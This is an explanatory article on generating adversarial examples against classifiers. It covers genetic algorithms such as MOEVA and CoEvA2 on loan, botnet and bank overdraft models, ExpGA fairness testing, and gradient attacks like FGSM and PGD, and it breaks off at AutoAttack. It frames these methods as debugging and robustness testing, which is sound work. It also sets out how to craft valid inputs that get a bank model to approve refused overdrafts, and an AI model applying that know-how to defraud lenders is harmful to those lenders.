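# Genetic algorithms and deep learning for generating adversarial examples: tables, images and text

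## What is an adversarial example, and why look for one when debugging a model?

An adversarial example is an input altered, or generated from scratch, so that a trained model gives a wrong output while the correct output stays the same. Researchers first studied such inputs in image recognition, where a change too small to notice could change a classifier's output. Later work produced them for text, sound, and tables of loan applications, patient records and network traffic. Attackers can use adversarial examples, but so can people who build and check models, since an input that makes a model fail for no good reason may point to something the model has learned badly.

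In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) imagine a fraud detector that flags a fraudulent payment of 100 euros but passes it as legitimate at 101. The payment is still fraudulent with the extra euro, so a small, plausible change has made the detector give a wrong answer.

In a worked notebook on credit risk, Hall (2019) trained a model to predict default among credit card customers in Taiwan, using XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. One customer, aged 24, had a credit limit of 40,000 Taiwan dollars and was two months behind on the latest bill. The model predicted a 0.595 probability of default, and the customer did default. Hall then tried ten values in each of four columns, two for repayment status and two for amounts paid, and left the other 19 columns unchanged. Across the resulting 10,000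 altered copies, the predicted probability ranged from 0.027 to 0.609.

That failure is less dramatic than it looks, because the rows at the bottom of the range describe customers who don't exist. They have a repayment status of −2.2, on a scale of whole numbers, and a September payment of more than half a million dollars against the limit of 40,000. Even if such a customer existed, the low prediction might be correct, because, as Hall remarks, someone whose payments exceed the credit limit cannot technically default. Hall uses "adversarial example" broadly, for any row that strongly moves the model's prediction. These rows don't meet the stricter definition above.

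### The definition, and what a searcher can see

Write x for the original input, y for its correct label and f for the target model, meaning the model under test. The task is to find a change d such that

d ∈ D(x) and f(x + d) ≠ y,

where D(x) is the set of allowed changes. Most of the difficulty hides in that set. For images the standard choice, which Dyrmishi and colleagues give as the most common definition, is every change no larger than some small number ε:

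‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The subscript p determines how size is measured. With p = 0, size is the number of entries changed; with p = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance; with p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single entry. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, the same classifier labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

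Whoever chooses ε assumes that y is still the right label for x + d, because the formula does not guarantee it. The assumption is safe for the sloth, since anyone can look at the picture. When a method generates an input from scratch, there is no x to stay close to, so the correct label has to come from somewhere else.

A search can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts, or targeted, where only one particular wrong label counts, such as "race car". If a model has only two classes, such as default and no default, there is only one wrong label, so the two kinds of search are the same.

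The searcher's access to the model matters more. White-box access means seeing the target model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how fast the model's error changes as each entry of the input changes. Black-box access means only submitting inputs and reading outputs. Each submission is a query, and the number of queries is a common measure of a search's efficiency. Some models return a probability along with the label, and a search can use changes in that probability as a guide. Others return only the label, which gives the search much less information. Dyrmishi and colleagues also recognise a grey-box case in between, where the searcher knows, for example, the architecture or the training data but not the parameters.

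Full access to a model does not guarantee a useful gradient. A tree model's output is a set of flat steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. In Hall's search, for example, the three lowest-scoring rows have August payments ranging from about 147,000 to 735,000 dollars, and the model gives all three exactly the same probability. Hall therefore had to search by querying the model, despite being able to inspect every tree.

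In *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors*, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to imitate the confidence scores of a black-box classifier, then moved the input along the imitation's gradients until the original classifier's answer changed. The drawback is the number of queries needed to train a good imitation, which they assumed was unlimited.

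### Debugging and attacking

Hall and Burt, a data scientist and a lawyer, describe model debugging as finding and fixing problems in machine learning systems. In O'Reilly's *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, they list four ways to find the problems: sensitivity analysis, residual analysis (studying the model's errors on records with known outcomes), comparison with a simple, trusted model, and security audits. They put adversarial search under sensitivity analysis, which involves making up interesting data and seeing what the model predicts for it. Sensitivity analysis also includes plots of the prediction against a chosen column and random attacks, which expose the model to large volumes of arbitrary input.

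The notebook combines several of these. Hall first plotted how the prediction for individual customers moved as the latest repayment status changed, and picked the customer with the widest swing. Hall then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each column, to choose four columns to vary. The adversarial search came next and produced surfaces showing the highest prediction for each pair of columns. Hall concluded from these surfaces that low payment amounts alone could raise the predicted risk of default, and that repayment status and payment amounts interacted in ways that the training data might never have contained. The earlier plots had already shown that the model relied too heavily on the latest repayment status.

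An attacker, such as someone trying to get a loan by fraud, needs only one input that works, but usually has to find it without access to the model's internals, using few queries and at some risk of detection. Someone debugging the model has its parameters, its training data and any gradients that exist, and doesn't need to avoid detection. But they want many failures of different kinds, because a thousand failing rows that all exploit the same column amount to one bug report. They also want some explanation of why each failure happened.

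Someone debugging a model also cares about failures that no attacker would cause. Kohli and colleagues, then at DeepMind, define a bug as programmers do, as any behaviour that departs from the specification of what a system should do. The usual test, on held-out data, measures how a model does on average and can miss rare failures entirely. In their example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards, agents that matched people on average at a 3D navigation task failed to reach the goal in some surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes. A search for the worst case took minutes to find failures that would otherwise have taken days to appear, if they appeared at all.

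The same article reports that many image models looked robust under weak attacks but got essentially 0% of the altered images right under stronger ones. Finding no adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the search was strong, which is why the choice of method matters when debugging a model.

Bennette and colleagues used adversarial examples less directly, to help find a classifier's high-confidence errors, the cases where it is nearly certain and wrong. In one earlier study, a classifier trained on light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs confidently labelled light-furred dogs as cats. To find such errors in unlabelled data, Bennette and colleagues measured how far each input had to move before the classifier's answer changed, and compared that with the typical distance for predictions of the same confidence. A person then labelled the inputs that needed a smaller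 change than expected. In experiments on data with only numerical columns, these inputs contained more errors than the classifier's confidence implied. The method alters inputs only to locate errors that the classifier makes on real, unaltered records.

RBC Borealis describes a test for model developers and validators at banks that checks whether changing an input by ε can change the model's prediction. The test searches near the input, optionally checking that candidates are valid, and returns any failures to the user. Hall, Curtis and Pandey's later book, *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023), gives debugging and security a chapter each, then works through an XGBoost model and an image classifier separately. Its chapter *Security for Machine Learning* cautions that textbook model assessment will not detect known vulnerabilities, including manipulation by outsiders, and recommends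 newer debugging techniques alongside audits.

### Cells, pixels and words

Structured data, also called tabular data, consists of rows with named columns. Each column has a type and limits on its values, and some columns have fixed relations to others. Unstructured data, such as images and text, has no named columns.

A pixel is a number between 0 and 255, so changing every pixel slightly still produces a valid image, nearly always of the same thing. A small change to a row in a table can make the row invalid. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort the rules that a row must obey into three groups. Some columns, such as date of birth or blood group, cannot change. Others have a type and a range, so an age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120. And some columns depend on each other, as when total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt. If only the mortgage figure is raised, the debts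 no longer add up to the total, and an automatic check would detect the error immediately.

Categories are a separate difficulty because software often stores them as a group of columns, one per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest (one-hot encoding). In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, a tool for testing tabular models. It treats a row as invalid unless each such group has exactly one 1 and 0 everywhere else. Switching to another category therefore means changing two entries at once, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. A method that adjusts every entry by a small fraction tends to leave values like 0.4, which correspond to no category. Silva and colleagues add that attacks built on the usual image distances frequently break the rules of tabular data, and that some evaluations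 count the invalid rows anyway.

A valid row can still fail to be an adversarial example. Changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed alters only one feature and leaves an ordinary row. But it also gives the lender a good reason to refuse the loan, so a model that changes its prediction is working correctly. A small distance between two table rows therefore doesn't guarantee that the new row could exist or that the correct label is unchanged.

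Text doesn't fit neatly with either tables or images. People group it with images because it has no columns, but it is made of discrete symbols, so a word can't be shifted by 0.0078 the way a pixel value can. Attacks on text change characters, words or whole sentences while trying to keep the result readable. Swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a review, much as changing one cell can alter the merits of a loan application.

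### Two families of method

Hall's grid worked because it had only 10,000 rows, from ten values in each of four columns. Using ten values in each of the model's 23 columns would make 10²³ rows, so searching more than a handful of columns requires a method for choosing which combinations to test.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate inputs, scores them with a fitness function, and makes new candidates from the better ones. The best-known kind, the genetic algorithm, uses selection, crossover and mutation. It needs only the target model's outputs, so it can be used on tree models, whose outputs stay flat between steps. The fitness function can reward wrong answers and penalise candidates that break a rule or change the input too much. The drawback is the number of queries, since every new candidate needs at least one.

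The other family, deep learning methods, includes two different approaches. One is the gradient attack, which takes derivatives through the target model, or an imitation of it, and changes the input in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in many small steps, bringing the input back within the allowed distance of the original whenever a step exceeds it. A gradient attack trains nothing new and starts afresh on every input.

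A trained generator is a separate neural network that produces adversarial inputs. It may be a generative adversarial network (GAN), a variational autoencoder (VAE), a diffusion model or a language model. (The "adversarial" in GAN refers to the contest between two networks during training. An ordinary GAN produces realistic data, not adversarial examples.) Training the generator takes a good deal of data, but afterwards it can produce a candidate in a single pass. Training may need access only to the target's outputs, not its internals, so a neural method does not have to be white-box. A neural target does not require a neural method either, since a genetic algorithm can test an image network.

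There is some reason to use evolutionary search for tables and neural methods for images. Tables have mixed types and hard rules, and many of the models used on them are trees without usable gradients. Image classifiers are mostly neural networks, and their inputs tolerate small steps. The case for neural methods looks weaker for text, because it consists of separate symbols, and the case for evolutionary search looks weaker for tabular models that are neural networks, because their gradients are available.

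Published attacks on tables do not follow the rule either. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 61 distinct attacks on tabular models. They counted 23 that used no gradients, 19 that used gradients, 15 that trained a model to produce the inputs, and 6 that mixed the approaches. These add up to 63, so at least one figure is slightly off. Only three of the gradient-free attacks and three of the mixed ones use genetic algorithms, while 13 of the 19 gradient attacks adapt methods first devised for images. These counts reflect what researchers chose to build, so a method that few people have tried on tables could still find the most adversarial examples there.

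## How does a genetic algorithm find an adversarial row in a table?

MOEVA is one of the few genetic algorithms built for tables. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) introduced it under the name MoEvA2. The user supplies a row that the target model classifies correctly and a list of rules that every real row obeys. MOEVA makes altered copies of the row, scores them, breeds new rows from the better ones, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, called generations.

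This is the usual loop of evolutionary search. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which parents and offspring compete for places in the next population. The program uses the score to choose both the parents and the survivors, so selection can only favour what the score measures.

### Turning rules into penalties

Simonetto and colleagues turn each validity rule into a penalty, which is zero when the row obeys the rule and otherwise usually grows with the size of the error. The search can then favor a row that misses a rule by a cent over one that misses it by a million, whereas a pass-or-fail check would score both the same.

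They first needed a language for writing the rules. Its grammar is short:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

Here ω is a rule and ψ is a quantity. A rule can join two smaller rules with "and" (∧) or "or" (∨), compare two quantities, or restrict a column f to a list of values. The symbol ⪰ stands for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. A quantity can be a constant c, a column f, a column's value xᵢ in the original row, or two quantities combined with ⊕, which stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

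Including the original value, xᵢ, in a rule makes it possible to restrict how that value changes. For example, in the network traffic data that Simonetto and colleagues use, an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections already made, so the new count must be at least xᵢ.

Each kind of rule has its own penalty:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), with τ a tiny positive number |
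| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | the absolute difference between ψ₁ and ψ₂ |
| f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | the distance from f to the nearest value in the list |
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | the sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |

The comparisons ≥ and > need no rows of their own, because swapping the two sides turns them into ≤ and <. An if-then rule can be written with "or". For example, in a dataset of web addresses, an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. If a is the number of times "http" appears and b is the number of slashes, the rule is "a ≤ 0 or b > 0". An address with one "http" and no slash has a penalty of 1 for the first half and τ for the second, and "or" takes the smaller, τ. Because τ is tiny but not zero, the address still counts as invalid.

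Loans supply a harder rule. When a borrower repays in equal monthly instalments, the instalment I depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L·R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1).

As an illustration, take an invented loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months. Its instalment is 332.14. Suppose a mutation changes the term to 60 months and leaves the other columns alone. The formula now requires an instalment of 222.44, but the row still contains 332.14, so the penalty is 109.70 before scaling. (The grammar has no powers. A strict translation of this rule would have to write out (1+R)^T as a product for each term on offer.)

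### The three objectives

MOEVA minimises three numbers for every candidate row x:

- g₁(x) = h(x), the model's predicted probability of the original class
- g₂(x) = ‖x − x₀‖ₚ, the distance from the original row x₀
- g₃(x) = Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ), the total penalty over all the rules

A row counts as a success if g₁ is below the model's decision threshold, g₂ is at most ε, and g₃ is zero. This version assumes two classes. With more classes, g₁ is the probability of the correct class in an untargeted search, and one minus the probability of the target class in a targeted search.

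In TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022), Maxime Cordy, one of MOEVA's designers, says the advantage of genetic algorithms is that the rules can go straight into the fitness function, alongside misclassification and distance. A gradient attack needs a differentiable loss function, and many rules don't provide one.

Simonetto and colleagues scale the columns to run from 0 to 1 and measure straight-line distance. They set the limit, ε, to 0.2 for loans and 4 for network traffic. On the loan data, the search can move one column by a fifth of its range, but it can't switch a category, because that changes two one-hot entries by 1 each, a distance of 1.41. On the network traffic data, it can move 16 columns from one end of their range to the other.

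### From one generation to the next

MOEVA starts with a population of identical copies of the original row. Simonetto and colleagues chose copies because they worked better than random rows in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. They argue that the original row already obeys every rule, so small changes to it have a fair chance of producing another valid row. A random row is very unlikely to be valid. An instalment picked at random between 0 and 2,000, to the nearest cent, satisfies the instalment formula about once in 200,000 attempts, and the loan data have nine other rules that relate columns to each other.

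The next step is crossover, in which the algorithm cuts two parent rows at the same two places and swaps the columns between the cuts. (In the main text of the paper, parents compete in pairs and the better row wins, but in the appendix they are picked at random.) Crossover changes nothing in the first generation, because the parents are identical, but later it can combine changes that arose separately. Suppose one copy of the invented loan has a new term of 60 months and the old instalment of 332.14, while another has the old term of 36 months and a new instalment of 250. Both break the formula. Swapping only the instalment column produces the original loan and a child with a term of 60 months and an instalment of 250, which is much closer to the 222.44 required for that term.

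Crossover can only rearrange values that the population already contains. New values come from polynomial mutation, which adds a random amount to a column:

x′ = x + δ·(x_max − x_min).

In the standard form, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets δ to (2u)^(1/(η+1)) − 1 if u is below one half, and to 1 − (2(1−u))^(1/(η+1)) otherwise. Larger values of η make small steps more likely. With η at 20, half of all mutations move a value by less than 3.3% of its range, but a few move it much further. MOEVA mutates only the columns that an attacker could change, and keeps each value within its own limits. The rows therefore never break rules about a single column, and the penalties mainly deal with relations between columns.

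The program then adds the children to the population and computes the three objectives for each row, querying the target model once per child. Three objectives don't give a single ranking, so MOEVA uses Pareto dominance to decide which rows to keep. One row dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one.

The table below shows three candidates from the invented loan, with changes in the term divided by 240 months and changes and errors in the instalment divided by 2,000. The model's scores are made up, and the decision threshold is 0.5.

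| Candidate | Term | Instalment | Score for default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 332.14 | 0.46 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| B | 60 | 250.00 | 0.45 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| C | 60 | 400.00 | 0.48 | 0.106 | 0.089 |

A has a lower score, a shorter distance and a smaller penalty than C, so A dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has the lower score and penalty but A is closer to the original. B doesn't dominate C, because C is slightly closer to the original. A and B therefore form the first front, the set of rows that no other row dominates. Removing them leaves C, which forms the second front.

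MOEVA fills the next population front by front until a front is too large for the remaining places. This happens often, because with three competing objectives a large share of the rows may be undominated. The original row can never be dominated, because it is the only row at distance zero. To choose rows from the front that doesn't fit, MOEVA uses reference directions, which come from a family of algorithms that began with NSGA-III in *An Evolutionary Many-Objective Optimization Algorithm Using Reference-Point-Based Nondominated Sorting Approach, Part I* (Deb and Jain, 2014). The program spreads reference points over the possible trade-offs between objectives and prefers rows near points that have few rows around them. This stops the population from filling up with, say, near-copies of A.

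The number of points depends on how finely the user divides each objective. According to the MOEA Framework documentation page *Class ReferencePointNondominatedSortingPopulation*, M objectives and p divisions give C(M+p−1, p) points, where C counts combinations. Three objectives with 12 divisions would give 91 points. MOEVA itself uses R-NSGA-III, a later variant that lets the user concentrate the points on a preferred region.

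The model gives the wrong answer for all three candidates, but none is an adversarial example yet because they all break the instalment rule. Later generations can fix this, because mutation changes the terms and instalments and selection favours rows with smaller errors. Suppose a row appears with a term of 55 months and the correct instalment for that term, 237.26. It lies 0.092 from the original and has no penalty. If the model gives it a score of 0.45, it dominates both A and B, and the search can drop them. Random changes to a continuous column would almost never produce a penalty of exactly zero, so in practice a program has to round the values or allow a small tolerance.

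The search stops after a set number of generations and returns its last population with the three scores for each row. Simonetto and colleagues used 1,000 generations for the network traffic data and 100 for everything else. On the loan data, 50 generations would have been nearly enough, since the success rate was 95.45% after 50, 97.48% after 100 and 98.45% after 200. On the network traffic data, it was 12.92% after 100 generations and 99.48% after 500, so stopping at 100 would have made the model look fairly robust.

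### How often MOEVA succeeds

Simonetto and colleagues tested MOEVA on four datasets. One of them, LCLD, comes from the loan records of Lending Club, an American online lender. The label is whether the borrower repaid the loan or the lender wrote it off. About 20% of the loans were written off. They removed columns that were mostly empty, redundant or unknown when the borrower applied, which left 47 columns, with 915,000 rows for training and 305,000 for testing. Lending Club itself controls 19 of the columns, so the search could not change them. There are ten relations between columns, seven of them non-linear, including the instalment formula.

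CTU-13 contains network traffic from a Czech university campus, some of it from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. It has 756 columns, and the search could change 432 of them. There are 360 relations between the columns, such as the rule that no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes. Only 0.74% of the rows are botnet traffic. The other two datasets describe Windows program files, some of them malware, and web addresses, half of them used for phishing. They have only seven and fourteen relations between columns, respectively.

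Both loan models score 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, and all the other models score about 0.97 or higher. Every search started from a row in the unwanted class, such as a defaulted loan, and the goal was to make the model put that row in the other class.

| Model | Data | Starting rows | Wrong answer, rules ignored | Wrong answer, rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
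| Neural network | LCLD | 4,000 | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Neural network | CTU-13 | 389 | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | LCLD | 4,000 | 61.84% | 41.51% |
| Random forest | CTU-13 | 389 | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Random forest | Malware | 1,308 | 100% | 39.30% |
| Random forest | Web addresses | 1,129 | 32.06% | 31.89% |

The last column shows the success rate, which is close to the maximum on the two neural networks. By contrast, C-PGD, a gradient attack that takes the rules into account, reached 9.85% on LCLD and found no adversarial examples on CTU-13.

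A random forest combines many decision trees and, like a single tree, has no useful gradient. MOEVA still found valid adversarial examples on all four forests, so lacking a gradient doesn't protect a model. An earlier attack designed for decision trees ignored the rules. It found no valid examples on three of the forests and reached a success rate of 8.50% on the web addresses.

The forests held up better than the networks trained on the same data, with 41.51% against 97.48% on the loans and 5.41% against 100% on the botnet traffic. The experiment can't establish that forests are more robust, because two explanations fit these results. A forest may have fewer adversarial examples within the allowed distance, or the search may miss examples that exist. It could miss them because a small mutation that doesn't cross a step in any tree leaves the score unchanged, so selection can't favor it.

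Comparing the last two columns helps to show what limited each search. MOEVA could always make the malware forest give a wrong answer, but in most cases only by breaking a rule. On CTU-13 the rules made little difference, because the forest rarely gave a wrong answer even when the search could ignore them. The rules also made little difference for the web addresses, lowering the success rate by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

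### An earlier search at a bank

MOEVA grew out of a search on a bank's own system. In 2020, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, tested the model that BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg had built to handle overdraft requests. When a payment would take an account below zero, the model approves the overdraft or refers the request to an employee with advice to refuse it. The model is a random forest of 500 trees with a test accuracy of 80%, and the system had handled more than 400,000 requests over 30 months. The bank risked someone adjusting a request and a customer's profile until the model approved an overdraft it should have refused. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) points out that people have more opportunities to manipulate the inputs as loan applications move online.

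Each request has 46 columns, and the search could change 16 of them. Existing attacks got wrong answers for up to 80% of the requests, but not one of the rows they produced was valid. Ghamizi and colleagues then wrote a genetic algorithm called CoEvA2. It has the same three objectives as MOEVA plus one for the attacker's profit, which favours larger overdrafts. It combines all four into one weighted sum:

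fitness = 2·(score) + 1·(distance) + 100·(1/overdraft amount) + 1,000·(penalty).

The weights came from the bank's requirements and experience, and they penalize broken rules very heavily. A penalty of 0.055 would add 55 to the fitness, while changing the model's score from 1 to 0 would subtract only 2. Lower fitness is better, so a valid row nearly always ranks above an invalid one, whatever the model's score.

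The program selects rows by tournament, drawing them in pairs and discarding the one with the worse fitness. This removes half the population, which crossover and mutation then refill. Each changeable column has a 1 in 16 chance of mutating, so on average one column changes per child. The algorithm ran for 10,000 generations with a population of 40 rows. Unlike MOEVA, it started from random values in the changeable columns.

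Ghamizi and colleagues drew 4,000 starting rows from requests that the model had correctly refused. For a success, the altered row had to be valid, get the model's approval, and ask for more than 1,000 currency units. The search managed this for 8.45% of them. They also removed parts of the fitness function to see what each contributed:

| Fitness function | Obeys the rules | Approved | Both | Both, and over 1,000 units |
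|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
| All four parts | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Without overdraft amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |

The first row is surprising because a search scored only on obeying the rules never produced a valid row. Its candidates started out random, and some ended up more than 1,000 units from the original request, in regions where hardly any combination of values is valid. Dropping distance from the full fitness function had the same effect. The distance term is usually there to keep a change hard to notice, but here it also kept the search near a row known to be valid. MOEVA does this more directly by starting from copies of the original row.

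Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that all four parts are crucial, which is true for an attacker who wants a large overdraft. Someone debugging the model may care about any wrong approval, and the version without the overdraft amount did slightly better by that measure, at 18.79% against 17.2%.

The search produced more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples from only about 340 starting rows. That is roughly 38 per starting row, nearly the whole final population of 40. Rows in one population descend from the same few ancestors, and in the successful runs they all ended up with the same maximum overdraft amount. So the number of separate faults is probably much closer to 340 than to 13,000, and may be even lower.

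The 4,000 searches took about 24 days on six processor cores, or nearly nine minutes per starting row. Much of that time may have been unnecessary. In the successful runs, the population satisfied the rules after about 100 generations and reached the maximum overdraft within 200. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen starting row needs no more than 200 generations.

MOEVA's main change was to replace the weighted sum with Pareto sorting. Someone who knows the bank no longer has to choose the weights, so the same program can run on loans, malware or network traffic once it has the rules for each. Pareto sorting may not find more adversarial rows, though. When Ghamizi and colleagues tried an earlier Pareto-sorting algorithm on the bank's problem, they saw only limited improvement over their existing weighted sum.

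### Searching for unequal treatment

A fitness function can describe faults other than a wrong label. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents ExpGA, which looks for cases where a model treats two people differently only because of a protected attribute such as gender, age or race. Each case is a pair of rows, x and x′, that differ only in the protected column but get different predictions, so f(x) ≠ f(x′).

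The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that the altered row keeps the original's label, and MOEVA relies on this assumption. ExpGA doesn't need to know the correct label. If the protected attribute should make no difference, two rows that differ only in that attribute should get the same answer, so a model that gives them different answers must be wrong about at least one.

ExpGA starts by choosing promising rows as seeds. For each row it runs LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the target's behaviour near that row and uses the weights to rank the columns by importance. A row becomes a seed if the protected column ranks high enough. Fan and colleagues set the cut-off for each dataset so that about 20% of a sample of 100 rows would qualify.

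The seeds form the first population. To score a row, ExpGA makes two versions of it with opposite values in the protected column, say male and female, and takes the difference between the model's probabilities:

fitness(x) = |Prob(x′) − Prob(x″)|.

A row with a large difference may need only a small change to put its two versions on opposite sides of the decision threshold. A row's chance of survival is proportional to its fitness. Crossover swaps a run of columns between two rows, and mutation gives each column except the protected one a 5% chance of changing to a similar value. After every generation, ExpGA checks all the rows and saves any new ones whose two versions get different answers. The search collects failures as it goes instead of converging on one best row, which makes it well suited to debugging.

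Fan and colleagues ran ExpGA for an hour at a time against a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), using three public datasets about income, credit and bank marketing. On average, 49% of the rows ExpGA tested were discriminatory, and it took about 0.2 seconds to find each one. These figures aren't comparable with MOEVA's, because MOEVA's success rate is the share of starting rows that lead to at least one adversarial example, while ExpGA's is the share of all the rows it generated and tested.

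ExpGA found 141,049 discriminatory rows in an hour when tested on the neural network trained on the income data, with gender as the protected attribute. ADF, which follows the network's gradients, found 24,974. ADF couldn't run on the other two kinds of model because they don't provide gradients.

Most of ExpGA's success seems to come from its genetic search rather than from its good starting rows. When Fan and colleagues kept the same starting rows but replaced the genetic algorithm with random exploration, the success rate fell to 6% or less in every case, and each discovery took six times as long.

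However, ExpGA has no counterpart to MOEVA's penalties. Mutation replaces a value with another of the same kind, but nothing keeps related columns consistent, and crossover can combine one person's education with another's job and working hours. Some of the 141,049 rows may therefore describe people who couldn't exist. Such a pair still shows that the model's output depends on gender for those values, but a bank or an employer would want to know whether any real applicant has similar ones.

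Fan and colleagues also tried ExpGA on film reviews, treating each word as a column and swapping words for near-synonyms. The share of discriminatory texts was between 1.5% and 5.7%, far below the rates for tables. They attribute this to a word having only a few synonyms that leave the sentence intact, while a cell in a table can take many other values.

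## How do neural methods generate adversarial images?

Gradient attacks suit images because a pixel, unlike a word, can change by a tiny amount. Trained generators can also make larger changes or produce an entire image.

### One step along the gradient

Training a neural network means changing its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. A gradient attack keeps the parameters fixed and treats the loss as a function of the image. Backpropagation, which computes the derivatives for training, can also compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, in a single pass back through the network.

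The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ∇ₓL for the derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each derivative is positive or negative, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative changes by the full ε. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted version, x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t)), which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t.

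A linear model with three inputs shows the arithmetic. Its weights are (2, −1, 3), its bias is −1, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which belongs to the positive class, the score is

2(0.5) − 1(0.5) + 3(0.2) − 1 = 0.1.

The loss rises as the score falls, so each input should move against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1, the new input is (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) and the new score is

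2(0.4) − 1(0.6) + 3(0.1) − 1 = −0.5.

The prediction is now wrong. The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and no change within the limit could lower it more.

With three inputs, the gradient is hardly needed, because there are only eight ways to move every input up or down by 0.1, and three of them flip the class. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear model gives each of them a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every input by 0.007 in the worst direction shifts the score by about 10.5, while choosing the directions at random typically shifts it by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out.

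Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument to explain why adversarial examples exist. They argued that networks behave too linearly because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Many tiny changes to the input can then add up to a large change in the output. As evidence, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM, which relies on a straight-line approximation, works on real networks. A change of 0.007 per pixel made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a change of 0.25 per pixel gave one neural network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. This change is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits because they are almost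 purely black and white.

### Many small steps

FGSM finds the most damaging change only when the model really is linear. In a neural network the slope changes as the image moves, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking shorter steps and computing the gradient again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

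xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image to the nearest point in the allowed set. When the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel, the projection treats each pixel separately:

Π(u)ᵢ = min(max(u ᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε).

A second clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. For example, take a pixel that starts at 0.50, with a limit of 0.03 and a step of 0.02. If the gradient is positive twice, the pixel goes to 0.52 and then to 0.54, which the projection reduces to 0.53. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel moves back to 0.51. Under a straight-line distance limit, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε when it is too long:

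Π(u) = x + ε(u − x)/‖u − x‖₂.

PGD often starts from a random point within the limit. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a given image and network, the runs ended with very similar losses, but their end points were about as far apart as random points within the limit. One image can therefore have a great many adversarial versions that raise the loss by about the same amount.

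Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the similar losses that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. If so, a model robust to PGD would also be robust to a wide range of attacks. The conjecture about the loss surface was reasonable, but it did not guarantee that an ordinary run of PGD would find the peaks.

### AutoAttack

One way for PGD to fail is purely numerical. Let zᵢ be the network's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

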